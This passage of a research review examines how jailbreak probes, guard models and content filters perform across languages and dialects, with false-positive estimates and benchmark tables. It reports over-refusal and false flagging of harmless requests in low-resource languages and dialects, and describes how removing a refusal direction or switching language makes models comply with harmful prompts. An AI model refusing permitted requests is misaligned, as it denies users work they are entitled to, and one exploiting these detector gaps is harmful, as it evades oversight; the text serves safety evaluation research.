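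Aziz and colleagues found lower scores for harmful prompts, which corresponds to the miss rate in the bottom row. The false positive rate would fall only if harmless prompts also scored lower, and the paper describes the drop mainly for harmful ones. If scores for harmless prompts didn't change, the false positive rate would stay at 0.1% while the miss rate rose to 58%.

### Errors from lost separation

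When the two groups of scores overlap, an operator can no longer catch most attacks without flagging many harmless prompts. For bell curves with the same spread, the AUROC fixes the distance d between the two means, in standard deviations:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The AUROC of 0.786 in Swahili gives d = 1.12. To catch 80% of harmful prompts, the threshold must lie 0.84 below their mean, which is only 0.28 above the mean of the harmless ones. About 39% of harmless prompts score higher than that.

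The same calculation for other languages, using the Qwen results on XSTest, gives these illustrative rates.

| Language | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged to catch 80% of harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.997 | 0.1% |
| French | 0.993 | 0.4% |
| Hindi | 0.931 | 10% |
| Telugu | 0.791 | 38% |
| Swahili | 0.786 | 39% |
| Amharic | 0.561 | 73% |

Flagging 80% of all prompts at random would also catch about 80% of the harmful ones, so the Amharic figure is barely better than guessing. These rates are estimated, not measured, and real scores may not follow the bell curves used to estimate them. The harmless prompts here are also deliberately difficult, so false positive rates for everyday requests should be much lower.

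In the more optimistic study, Aziz and colleagues reasonably treat an AUROC of 0.85 as evidence that the information is present. By the same calculation, a probe with that AUROC would flag about 27% of harmless prompts when set to catch 80% of harmful ones. The harmless prompts in their study were ordinary instructions.

Resetting the threshold for each language can correct a shift in scores, but it can't restore lost separation between harmful and harmless requests. In English, Schwarz adjusted the threshold to matched harmful and harmless pairs, and the cross-validated error was still 23% to 33%. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, draw the same distinction for vision-language models. When they tested probes on other benchmarks, the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67, which is too low for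 any threshold to make the detector useful.

When a probe separates harmful from harmless prompts less well in another language, its false positive rate at a fixed English threshold depends on where the overlapping scores fall. Suppose the threshold stays at 3.09 and the AUROC in Amharic is 0.561. If harmless Amharic prompts score the same as harmless English ones, the detector flags 0.1% of them and 0.2% of the harmful Amharic prompts. If both Amharic groups instead score halfway between the English groups, it flags about 10% of the harmless prompts and 15% of the harmful ones.

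### Which way scores move

The direction of the shift therefore matters most for an operator who uses one threshold everywhere, and the evidence on it is mixed.

The most direct measurement comes from a detector that isn't a probe. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) scores prompts by the similarity of their sentence embeddings to a stored set. In English, a threshold of 0.780 gave a false positive rate of 1%. In Russian, Chinese and Arabic, thresholds of 0.72 to 0.74 gave rates of 1.2% to 1.5%. The English threshold would presumably flag fewer harmless prompts in those languages than in English. At these settings, the detector caught less than 9% of harmful prompts, so it was of little use in any language.

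Oppong and colleagues found a less regular pattern with English-trained probes. Hausa and Twi prompts often got low harm estimates. Amharic prompts got higher estimates in some settings, particularly on Qwen and Mistral. Swahili prompts also got higher estimates on Mistral, where harmless Swahili prompts scored slightly higher than harmful ones. The researchers suggest that the probe was reacting to broad features that resemble those of unsafe prompts. If harmless Amharic and Swahili prompts share these features, the probe would produce false positives, but the results don't establish that.

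A downward shift can also cause false alarms if a detector flags low scores. Yoo and colleagues studied a safeguard that intervenes when a model's activations fall too low on the assistant direction. With the threshold set in English, the model's average state while answering normally was above the threshold in English and below it in all 30 other languages, with the lowest-resource languages furthest below. The safeguard is not a jailbreak detector, and the result describes averages rather than individual prompts, but it shows that a threshold set in English can be unsuitable for other languages.

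### An indirect estimate of false positives

Aziz and colleagues ran a classifier as part of a method for changing a model's refusals. It combined ten directions instead of one, and they set its threshold on high-resource languages. They added v to the activations, which pushes the model to refuse, when the classifier judged a prompt harmful, and removed v when it judged the prompt harmless. They report how often the model refused after this step, and the Gemma results allow a rough estimate of the classifier's false positives.

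When the method also used some examples from each target language, Gemma refused nearly every harmful prompt that the classifier flagged. If Gemma also refuses nearly every *harmless* prompt that the classifier flags, the classifier's false positive rate is at most about Gemma's refusal rate on harmless prompts. With the threshold from high-resource languages, that refusal rate was 3.8% in Swahili, 4.4% in Burmese, 5.2% in Sinhala, 6.4% in Khmer, 12.6% in Amharic and 19.6% in Yoruba.

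The true rates could be a good deal lower. Unmodified Gemma already refused 30.4% of the harmless Yoruba prompts, so many of the remaining refusals in Yoruba are probably Gemma's own. GPT-4o-mini, which labeled the refusals, also overcounted them. In a check of 600 responses in the six languages, people judged that 473 were not refusals, but GPT-4o-mini labeled 32 of those as refusals. Without the same figures for English, the limits can't show whether there is a disparity with English.

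The researchers then added 32 harmless and 32 harmful examples from each target language. Averaged over the three models, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 54.5% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from 10.1% to 12.7%. Refusals of harmless prompts increased in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and language. An original threshold that was too high for these languages, as a downward shift implies, would explain these increases, but they don't prove it because the examples also changed the classifier's weights. The results do show that correcting a downward shift can give harmless users more false positives.

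### Is the refusal direction universal?

The argument about transfer began with a stronger claim by Wang and colleagues, that refusal directions are close to universal among languages in which a model reliably refuses harmful prompts. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in English, as in the formula for v, and chose the version whose removal from the activations most reduced refusals. When they removed this English direction, models also stopped refusing harmful prompts in the other languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well.

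Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in their test, and Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in it before any change. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 24.7% of harmful prompts in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik, compared with 4.9% in English.

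Compliance can't rise much from 92%, so Ivanova measured how much of the remaining room each direction used:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before).

Removing the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 97.7%, about 81% of the possible increase (Δ ≈ 0.81). Removing the Bashkir direction lowered it to 72.2% (Δ = −1.30). Removing the Tajik direction had no effect in Tajik. The Belarusian direction worked nearly as well as the English one in most languages, but much less well in Bashkir.

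So the English direction seems to matter in all these languages, while a direction computed from a language the model handles badly may be useless even in that language. This is a reason to train a probe on English rather than on a few hundred Bashkir prompts alone. Aziz and colleagues similarly found that, for detection with few examples, the direction from a high-resource language with a new threshold usually beat a direction computed from the target language.

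Ivanova tested only one model and three languages, and checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than of the three languages tested. The check was weakest for Bashkir, so bad translations may partly explain the probe's failure in that language.

A universal direction would not guarantee a fair detector. Removing a direction shows whether the model uses it, but a detector also needs harmless prompts in each language to score below the same threshold. Prompts in one language can all be shifted toward higher scores even when the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is parallel across languages, as in the example where a language added the same numbers to every prompt.

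Harmful and harmless prompts can also be poorly separated in a language even when its direction is parallel to the English one. Wang and colleagues measured how cleanly the two kinds of prompt formed separate clusters, on a scale with a maximum of 1. On Llama the score was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German, although German is a high-resource language and Llama refused nearly all the harmful German prompts. Ivanova found 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir. These scores use all the activations, so a probe that reads only the most useful direction could separate the prompts better.

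Some of the missing signal may be in other layers of the model. Ivanova took the English direction from layer 30, where it was almost at right angles to the Bashkir direction. The two were more alike around layers 35 to 40, and for Tajik the best match was around layers 20 to 25. A probe that reads only the layer that works best in English could therefore miss information in other layers. Anthropic's probe reads every layer and might avoid this problem, but only if its training prompts include languages in which the signal appears at other layers.

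## Guard models and refusals when the request changes language

Some tests of guard models report false positive rates by language, unlike the main studies of English-trained probes. Guard models read text rather than activations, but both kinds of detector depend on how a language model processes the request, so a tokenizer that breaks Amharic into fragments could cause errors in either. Some probes, including Anthropic's, are also trained on a guard model's scores. But each guard model has its own underlying model, training data and threshold, so tests of guard models can't give a probe's false positive rate, or even show whether that rate would rise or fall in a given language. They can show whether changing only the language changes a detector's verdicts, and how much detectors differ.

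### The same action with a translated request

The most tightly controlled test involves agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a bank account. An agent guard checks each step before the agent takes it. Its job differs somewhat from a jailbreak detector's because the danger is often an instruction hidden in a web page or email, not the user's request.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, built the benchmark LinguaGuardBench and ran 19 guards on it. The benchmark has 1,220 labeled steps from 58 user instructions, and 868 of the steps are safe. They translated each instruction into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left the agent's reasoning, its earlier actions and the step under review unchanged.

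A placebo version changed only the spaces in the English instruction, to measure how often a guard changes its verdict for no good reason. Nemotron 3.5 30B, an open model, changed its verdict on 4.2% of steps. Six English rewordings, including typing errors and a casual style, served as a further control.

The table gives each guard's false positive rate in English and the change in percentage points after translation. Claude Sonnet 5 was not among the guards tested in Swahili and Amharic.

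| Guard | English FPR | German | French | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | +4.7 | +0.1 | +4.1 | −0.8 | +5.0 |
| TS-Guard | 7.1% | +3.6 | +1.0 | +2.8 | −2.2 | +1.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 30.3% | +0.3 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.8 | +2.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 43.8% | −7.6 | −5.4 | −3.8 | −5.3 | −3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.2% | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

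Nemotron wrongly blocked about 40 more safe steps in German than in English, and slightly more than that in Amharic. A shortage of training data probably doesn't explain the German result, because German is one of the best-resourced languages after English. French is similarly well resourced, and Nemotron wrongly blocked safe steps at nearly the same rate in French as in English.

Unlike the other guard models, ShieldAgent blocked more safe steps in English than in any other language. It caught about as many unsafe steps in the other languages as in English. Its rates are less reliable than the other models' because it judges everything the agent has done so far, while the labels apply to single steps.

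The relative size of a change also depends on the starting rate. TS-Guard's rate rose by about half, from 7.1% in English to 10.7% in German, whereas Nemotron's rise was larger in percentage points but only about a seventh of its English rate.

A guard model's block rate can stay about the same across languages even when many of its verdicts change. Nemotron's verdicts differed from its English ones for 6.4% of requests in Swahili and 6.0% in German. In German the changes mostly added blocks, but in Swahili the added and removed blocks nearly cancelled out. Some Swahili speakers would therefore still face blocks that English speakers avoid.

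Some of the smaller guards mainly missed more attacks. In Amharic, Nemotron Nano 9B's detection rate for unsafe steps fell by 7.4 percentage points, and its false positive rate fell by 1.4 points.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was perfectly stable, but apparently because it ignored the request. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the user's instruction, its 3,660 verdicts on the English version stayed the same, because the agent's actions contained everything it needed. A jailbreak detector has to judge the request itself, so this result is weak evidence that frontier models would be equally stable as jailbreak detectors.

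### A few instructions with many blocks

The extra blocks were concentrated in a few instructions. For a request to recommend a highly rated hotel in Paris, TS-Guard blocked 12% of the 26 steps, but 92% when the request was in Turkish, which is about 21 more blocks. Across the whole benchmark, TS-Guard blocked about 24 more safe steps in Turkish, so this request could account for most of the increase if its steps were mainly safe. Nemotron blocked 36% of the steps for "Please show me my unread emails", but 93% when the request was in Amharic.

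This means some ordinary tasks nearly stop working for users while others are unaffected. It also makes the averages less certain. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treated the 589 agent runs as independent when there are only 58 instructions. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so mistranslations could have affected a few instructions in those languages.

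They suggest two explanations. The agent's English reasoning restates the request in about 60% of steps, and some guards may react to the mismatch between that reasoning and an instruction in, say, Turkish. Other guards may be more likely to flag a request because it is in a foreign language. TS-Guard's verdicts changed more often on steps with a restatement (4.1 points above its placebo rate, against 2.4 without one), which fits the first explanation. Nemotron's changed more often on steps without one (2.8 points against 1.8), which fits the second. The differences are small, and they proposed the explanations after seeing the results. If the mismatch matters, the test may exaggerate the problem for people whose agents reason in the user's own language.

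The English rewordings changed Nemotron's false positive rate by no more than 1.5 points, so new wording alone does not explain its increase in German. Tone had a larger effect on some smaller guards. A polite, wordy style lowered Nemotron 3 Nano 4B's rate by 4.8 points and raised Qwen 3.5 9B's by 3.0 points. Changing the register within English can therefore affect the rate as much as translation does, and the direction of the effect also depends on the guard.

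### Harmless prompts in Southeast Asian languages

Guards that judge the user's prompt are closer to jailbreak detectors, and some show much larger gaps between languages. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) translated 600 English prompts into seven Southeast Asian languages with Google's translation system, and human editors then revised the translations. The published percentages are consistent with 251 harmless prompts in each language. The table gives the share of these prompts that each system flagged.

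| System | English | Vietnamese | Thai | Indonesian | Tagalog | Tamil | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 9.2% | 8.0% | 11.2% | 10.4% | 25.5% | 45.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 12.0% | 12.4% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.2% | 52.2% | 51.4% | 54.2% | 50.6% | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 23.1% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 13.1% | 9.6% | 17.1% |
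| OpenAI Moderation | 5.2% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Llama Guard 4 flagged harmless Tamil prompts about five times as often as harmless English ones. The earlier Llama Guard 3 flagged harmless prompts at nearly the same rate in both languages. An operator who tested only in English before upgrading from Llama Guard 3 to Llama Guard 4 would have seen the false positive rate fall and missed that it quadrupled for Tamil prompts.

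The editors could make translated prompts ruder if that sounded more natural, so the wording does not match perfectly. This probably doesn't explain the Tamil result, because Llama Guard 3 received the same prompts.

Llama Guard 4 caught an estimated 70% or so of the harmful prompts in English and about 76% in Tamil. These estimates are derived from the published scores, including F1, which combines precision with the share of harmful prompts caught. The model therefore flagged a similar share of harmful prompts in both languages, but far more harmless ones in Tamil. Raising the threshold for flagging Tamil prompts would reduce the false positives but would also let more attacks through.

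By the same calculation, Llama Guard 3 missed about 21% of harmful prompts in English and 43% in Burmese, although its false positive rate was slightly lower in Burmese. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the Burmese prompts, harmful or harmless.

Tasawong and colleagues also had native speakers write harmless and harmful prompts about local topics, each in English and in their own language. These harmless prompts were easier than the translated ones. Llama Guard 4 flagged at most 1% of the English versions and less than 2% of the Indonesian and Vietnamese ones, but it flagged 21.0% of the Tamil, 18.6% of the Burmese and 7.6% of the Thai. I find this more worrying than the results on translated prompts, because clumsy translation can't be the cause and the prompts are closer to everyday use.

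Speakers of a language can also disagree about what is harmless. The benchmark includes a third set of prompts about local taboos, and some annotators considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe while others did not. The study labels such prompts "sensitive" and counts them as safe, so some of the false positives on that set are contestable. Others look like plain mistakes, such as Llama Guard 3 flagging an English request for a newsletter telling people in Myanmar that they may touch Buddhist monks without permission, which the annotators considered fine.

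### Refusals and misunderstandings in African languages

A harmless request may go unanswered because a detector flagged it, the model refused it or the model did not understand it. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) separated refusals from failures to understand. They had native speakers correct machine translations of 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a guide to getting "an edge in online exams". They then sorted each model's responses into answers, refusals and "deflections", which are off-target or incoherent replies.

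The table averages their results over eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 4 Maverick.

| Language | Answered | Refused | Off-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.6% | 47.8% | 12.6% |
| Swahili | 37.6% | 44.6% | 17.8% |
| Hausa | 31.5% | 44.3% | 24.3% |
| Igbo | 34.4% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Amharic | 31.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Chichewa | 31.3% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Yoruba | 28.8% | 33.0% | 38.3% |

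The models refused close to half of these prompts in English and, on average, somewhat fewer in the African languages. Akinode and colleagues see no clear gap because the models vary. GPT-5.2 refused 72% in English and 45% in Amharic, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 46% and 49%.

Yoruba speakers were refused least often but also got the fewest answers, because off-target replies were three times as common as in English. Counting only refusals misses this problem, and reducing flags or refusals would not fix it.

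The split between refusals and off-target replies is uncertain in some languages. GPT-4.1 sorted the responses, and in a check on harmful prompts its labels matched those of native speakers for 80% of responses in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. The paper is also inconsistent about whether translators adapted the harmless prompts to local settings, so the requests may not match exactly across languages.

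These harmless prompts are deliberately difficult, so the refusal rate of nearly half may not reflect everyday use. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used plainer harmless prompts in ten African languages, such as a question about the legal requirements for registering a charity in Goma, and the models tested generally refused few of them.

Llama Guard models and WildGuard mostly erred by missing harmful prompts in African languages, while the other guard models more often flagged harmless ones. The paper does not give false positive rates by language, so readers cannot tell whether the models flag harmless prompts more often in Yoruba than in Swahili.

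A side result from Azime and colleagues is closer to a test of the safeguards on a commercial frontier model. They used several models to judge other models' responses, and some requests to the judges failed or were blocked. When the original prompt was harmless, requests to Claude Fable 5 failed or were blocked in 12 of 350 cases in English (3.4%) and 40 of 370 in African languages (10.8%). Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol had no such failures in 823 cases in either set.

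The threefold difference may come from classifiers, since Anthropic runs them on every request to the Fable models. But the paper does not separate classifier blocks from refusals by the model or other failures, although the researchers retried each blocked request up to three times. The judge also read another model's response along with the prompt, and that response could have caused the block. The researchers stopped the Fable run early because of its many rejections, so the English and African-language items may not match. Repeating the test with only the harmless prompts would be easy and much more informative.

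### Resource level as a predictor

In LinguaGuardBench, the number of changed verdicts rose roughly as a language's resources fell. Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average share of changed verdicts above the placebo rate was 1.5 points in French, 2.1 in German, 3.1 in Turkish, 4.2 in Swahili and 4.4 in Amharic. But whether false positives rose or fell did not follow resource level. Swahili and Amharic are in the same resource category, yet TS-Guard's false positive rate fell in one and rose in the other.

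The results for Southeast Asian languages don't follow a simple gradient either. LakeraGuard flagged harmless prompts most often in Vietnamese, while Llama Guard 4 flagged them slightly less often in Vietnamese than in English. The alphabet alone doesn't explain the differences, since Llama Guard 4 had a high false positive rate in Tagalog, which uses Latin letters, and a nearly normal rate in Thai, which does not.

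Some models are more vulnerable to harmful prompts in English than in low-resource languages, contrary to the usual expectation. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations on 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, collecting 1.9 million responses. Twenty-two configurations showed this pattern, including all 16 configurations of Grok, which gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

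To separate possible causes, they used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. Their version estimates the probability of a safe response as

P(safe) = σ(α · [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

Here θ is the model's general robustness and δ is its adjustment for the language. The difficulty consists of β for the prompt, γ for the language, and τ for that prompt in that language. The factor α describes how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. For English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

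With invented values of α = 1, θ = 1 and β = 0, a model responds safely 73% of the time in English. In a language with γ = 0.5, the figure falls to 62%, but if the model is unusually cautious in that language (δ = 1), it rises to 82%. A model can therefore be safer in a language than in English even if that language is harder for models in general.

The count of 22 overstates how common the reversal is, because most models appear several times with different randomness settings. All four DeepSeek configurations, for example, are the same model. On a second dataset, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, but they included eight GPT configurations that had not done so before and eight fewer from Grok. The reversal therefore appears on both benchmarks, though which models show it depends partly on the prompts.

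A model might also seem safer in Bengali because it doesn't understand the request. The researchers checked Grok's safe responses and attributed only 2.2% to incomprehension. In TukaBench, by contrast, native speakers judged 26% of Grok-3's replies to harmful Swahili prompts to be off-target. The two checks used different prompts, Grok versions and definitions, and a language model sorted the responses in the first, so the 2.2% may be too low.

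All the prompts in this study were harmful, so it gives no false positive rates. In TukaBench, Grok-3 refused 32% of the harmless prompts in English and 33% in Swahili, while Grok-4.3 refused 52% in English and 46% in Swahili. These figures don't show the increase in refusals of harmless requests that greater caution in low-resource languages could cause.

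## Dialects and mixed language in current safety systems

No published study appears to report how often jailbreak probes flag harmless prompts written in a dialect. Mishra and colleagues tested dialect only in harmful prompts. The closest evidence comes from filters for image generators, a commercial service that screens messages, and classifiers built for other tasks.

One image filter's false positive rate rose by 28 percentage points when the prompts changed from standard to Chicano English, not far short of Llama Guard 4's 36-point rise between English and Tamil. This is surprising because an English dialect shares most of its words with standard English, so a detector trained on English ought to handle it better than Tamil or Amharic.

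### Three image filters and five dialects

Image generators often check prompts before producing an image. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested three filters that can do this on 2,400 harmless and 2,216 toxic prompts, each in standard American English and five dialects. The harmless prompts began as short photo captions, which GPT-5.4 expanded with details such as lighting and lens settings. GPT-5.4 then rewrote every prompt in each dialect, so all six versions describe the same picture.

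NSFW-T, a small open classifier, and OpenAI's moderation service both read the text of the prompt. LatentGuard reads a text encoder's embeddings of the prompt and flags the prompt if they closely match a stored harmful concept. This makes it the nearest of the three to a probe, although the encoder is far smaller than a chatbot. (Despite the name, it is not the Latent Guard that Mishra and colleagues tested.)

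The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each filter flagged.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| African American | 32.4% | 8.1% | 0.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% | 0.2% |

The NSFW-T filter flagged twice as many harmless prompts in African American English as in standard English. It seems to give prompts in African American English higher scores whether or not they are toxic, because its average score rose by about the same amount for harmless prompts (0.14) and toxic ones (0.13). The filter therefore also caught more of the toxic prompts in African American English (88.1%) than in standard English (71.6%).

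In Chicano English, NSFW-T's average score rose by 0.23 for harmless prompts but by only 0.05 for toxic ones, so the filter also seems to have become worse at telling them apart. A ceiling effect may explain part of this, since scores cannot exceed 1 and many toxic prompts already scored high. In Jamaican English, the filter flagged half as many harmless prompts as in standard English and slightly more toxic ones.

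LatentGuard's false positive rate more than doubled in African American and Singaporean English and fell by two-thirds in Indian English. The rise in flags on harmless prompts is the real problem for users. Kim and colleagues instead emphasise that LatentGuard flagged more toxic prompts in four of the five dialects, which they call over-flagging, although flagging a toxic prompt is the correct decision.

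LatentGuard's results on Chicano English show why average scores can mislead. Harmless prompts in the dialect scored higher on average than those in standard English, but the filter flagged slightly fewer of them, though the difference in flags could be due to chance. Only prompts near the threshold can change the false positive rate, so most of the rise in average score must have come from prompts well below it.

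OpenAI's service flagged between two and six of the 2,400 harmless prompts in every variety, so any effect of dialect on its false positives was tiny. It did miss more toxic prompts. It caught 30.0% of them in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. (Nearly a fifth of the "toxic" prompts ask for logos or cartoon characters, which may be partly why it caught so few in any variety.)

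The service also caught fewer toxic prompts in dialect outside English. It caught 31.9% in standard German but 24.1% in Bavarian, and 27.7% in standard Arabic but 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. Its false positive rate stayed below 0.5% in all four varieties.

### Dialect, typing errors and casual style

A filter might react to the dialect itself or to any text that looks unusual. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard English prompts until their embeddings were as far from the originals as those of the dialect versions.

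Typing errors changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so unfamiliar spelling alone cannot explain its errors on African American or Chicano English. Typing errors affected LatentGuard more. Its false positive rate rose by 3.1 points with typing errors matched to African American English and by 4.3 points with the dialect itself. For Jamaican English, the increases were 5.2 points with matched typing errors and 2.7 points with the dialect.

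Kim and colleagues conclude that the filters respond to features of dialect rather than to unusual text in general. The results for NSFW-T fit that conclusion, but on harmless prompts LatentGuard responded about as strongly to typing errors as to dialect. If a probe behaved like LatentGuard, it would also flag more harmless prompts from learners of English and people who type carelessly.

The test may not have measured dialect as people write it. GPT-5.4 translated the prompts using a few examples of each dialect, and no native speakers checked the results. Kim and colleagues had another model translate the prompts back into standard English, and an automated judge found the same content in 98.5% of pairs. This is good evidence that the prompts kept their meaning, but it doesn't show that the dialect was authentic.

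Some of the published dialect examples look merely casual. One harmless prompt about a train at a station scored 0.15 on NSFW-T in standard English, while the "Chicano English" version, which includes the phrase "inside lights all glowing and stuff", scored 0.93. Nothing in that phrase is particular to Chicano English. The original was a list of keywords separated by commas, as experienced users of image generators often write, so the rewriting changed the register as well as the dialect. Kim and colleagues did not test a casual version in standard English, which might have scored just as high.

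Kim and colleagues also tested two safeguards that change the picture instead of blocking the prompt. PromptGuard adds a learned safety instruction to the prompt's embeddings, while Safe Latent Diffusion steers the image during generation. They counted an image as over-censored if the safeguard made it match the request noticeably less well. By this measure, PromptGuard over-censored 20% of harmless requests in standard English and 40% to 50% in the dialects. Safe Latent Diffusion over-censored less than 1% in every variety. The measure does not distinguish censorship from lower image quality, so the PromptGuard figures probably overestimate censorship.

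### Ukrainian, Surzhyk and other mixtures

Many people mix languages in everyday writing, which linguists call code-switching or code-mixing. Surzhyk blends Ukrainian and Russian, often within a sentence, and Hinglish does the same with Hindi and English.

*SITO* tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens text for fraud, romance scams, bullying and three other harms, none of which is jailbreaking. About half of the 2,332 messages and conversations in the test set are harmless, and most of those are meant to resemble harmful ones.

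| Language | Harmless messages flagged | 95% interval | Harmful messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3% | 0.7% to 2.4% | 88.6% |
| Ukrainian, original | 4.3% | 2.1% to 8.7% | 92.6% |
| Ukrainian, translated from English | 0.8% | 0.1% to 4.6% | 94.1% |
| Surzhyk | 0.0% | 0.0% to 7.6% | 97.9% |
| Ukrainian and Russian | 0.0% | 0.0% to 8.4% | 95.2% |
| Ukrainian and English | 2.3% | 0.4% to 12.1% | 100.0% |
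| Ukrainian in Latin letters | 0.0% | 0.0% to 8.6% | 97.6% |

The service flagged none of the roughly 47 harmless Surzhyk messages, but with so few messages, the false positive rate could still be several times the English one. Across the last four groups combined, it flagged one of about 170 harmless messages, so a combined false positive rate above roughly 3% is unlikely. It also caught at least as many harmful messages in these groups as in English, so it does not seem to have avoided false positives by ignoring mixed text.

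The higher rate in original Ukrainian came entirely from one kind of test case. A language model made these cases by removing the harmful part of a harmful message, such as a request for money, while keeping most of the wording. The service flagged 7 of the 36 cases written in Ukrainian, 3 of the 111 in English and none of the 12 translated from English into Ukrainian. *SITO* therefore attributes the difference to the test cases more than to the language.

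That is plausible, because an automated judge found many first drafts of these edited messages still harmful, and some of the corrected versions may have kept traces of the harmful content. But twelve translated cases are too few to settle it. If the service flagged them at the same rate as the Ukrainian originals, there would still be about a 7% chance of it flagging none of the twelve.

Language models wrote every message in the test, including those in Surzhyk, which has no standard form and varies considerably between speakers. One person reviewed a fifth of the Ukrainian and mixed messages. The vendor engaged a software company for the study, and that company paid for the study, though the vendor had no editorial control.

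*A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey of research on mixed language, reports that models tend to become less safe as prompts mix languages more.

The closest test of a probe on mixed language is in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026), where the probes detect a model's wrong answers rather than jailbreaks. Singh trained linear probes on questions in either Hindi or English, then tested them on Hinglish, which mixes the two. Across three models, the AUROC was 0.88 to 0.94 for probes trained on English and 0.94 to 0.99 for those trained on Hindi. This suggests that mixing two languages does not necessarily destroy the information a probe relies on.

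Singh's Hinglish result is probably optimistic. Singh made the Hinglish questions by replacing some words in the Hindi ones with English words from a dictionary, so the Hindi-trained probes had already seen close versions of the test questions. One of the models, Mistral, answered fewer than 1% of the Hinglish questions correctly, which leaves at most about 20 correct answers to test the probe on. Singh reports no false positive rates.

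### Refusals and a stated identity

Some research suggests that dialect makes a model *less* cautious. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia on sensitive subjects such as race and politics. Some prompts began by stating the user's identity, such as a Black man who is a sales executive. Others gave no identity but put the instruction in African American English or Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore.

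The dialect instructions drew far fewer refusals than the stated identities did, which Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak". But a standard English instruction with no stated identity also drew few refusals, slightly fewer than the African American English instruction and somewhat more than the Singlish one. Most of the drop therefore came from leaving out the stated identity.

Only one of the two models refused anything, and nearly all of its refusals were requests for clarification, such as asking for the rest of the sentence, rather than refusals on safety grounds. Haq and Saldías count these as refusals because the user still doesn't get an answer. That is reasonable for studying quality of service, but a jailbreak detector has no equivalent error. Haq and Saldías also used only one wording for each dialect, and the one in African American English appears to contain a typo.

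The difference in refusal rates between dialect and standard English can be small when a test compares them directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 42% of prompts in African American English and 39% in standard English. Its refusals typically cited profiling or judging individuals as the problem, so they had more to do with the task than with the dialect. The two other models refused almost no prompts.

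### False anger in African American English

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence of false positives on real writing, though it studies emotion detection. The researchers scored 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles for the density of African American English, using features such as habitual "be" and "ain't". They then collected emotion labels for 875 tweets, about half of them dense in the dialect.

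The study avoids a weakness of the older toxicity research, in which annotators who did not know the dialect decided what counted as offensive. Only African American annotators fluent in the dialect labeled the dialect-dense tweets. But there were only three of them, and just one annotator labeled about a quarter of those tweets.

SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with little dialect and 60% of the dialect-dense ones. Both rates are high partly because Dorn and colleagues counted any anger score of at least 0.05 as a detection. GPT-4o-mini, which has no such threshold, wrongly detected anger 2.8 times as often in the dialect-dense tweets as in those with little dialect, so the threshold alone does not explain the disparity.

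Swearing probably explains part of the gap. The measure of dialect density counts the n-word and certain uses of "ass", so tweets that score higher on it tend to contain more of these words. Emotion labels from the models and from annotators outside the community were more strongly associated with these features than labels from fluent annotators were.

GPT-4o-mini wrongly detected joy about 1.6 times as often in the tweets with little dialect as in those with more. The models therefore associated this dialect with anger in particular, rather than assigning more emotions to unfamiliar English in general. A probe for threats or harassment could plausibly learn a similar association.

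### Why dialect raises some rates and lowers others

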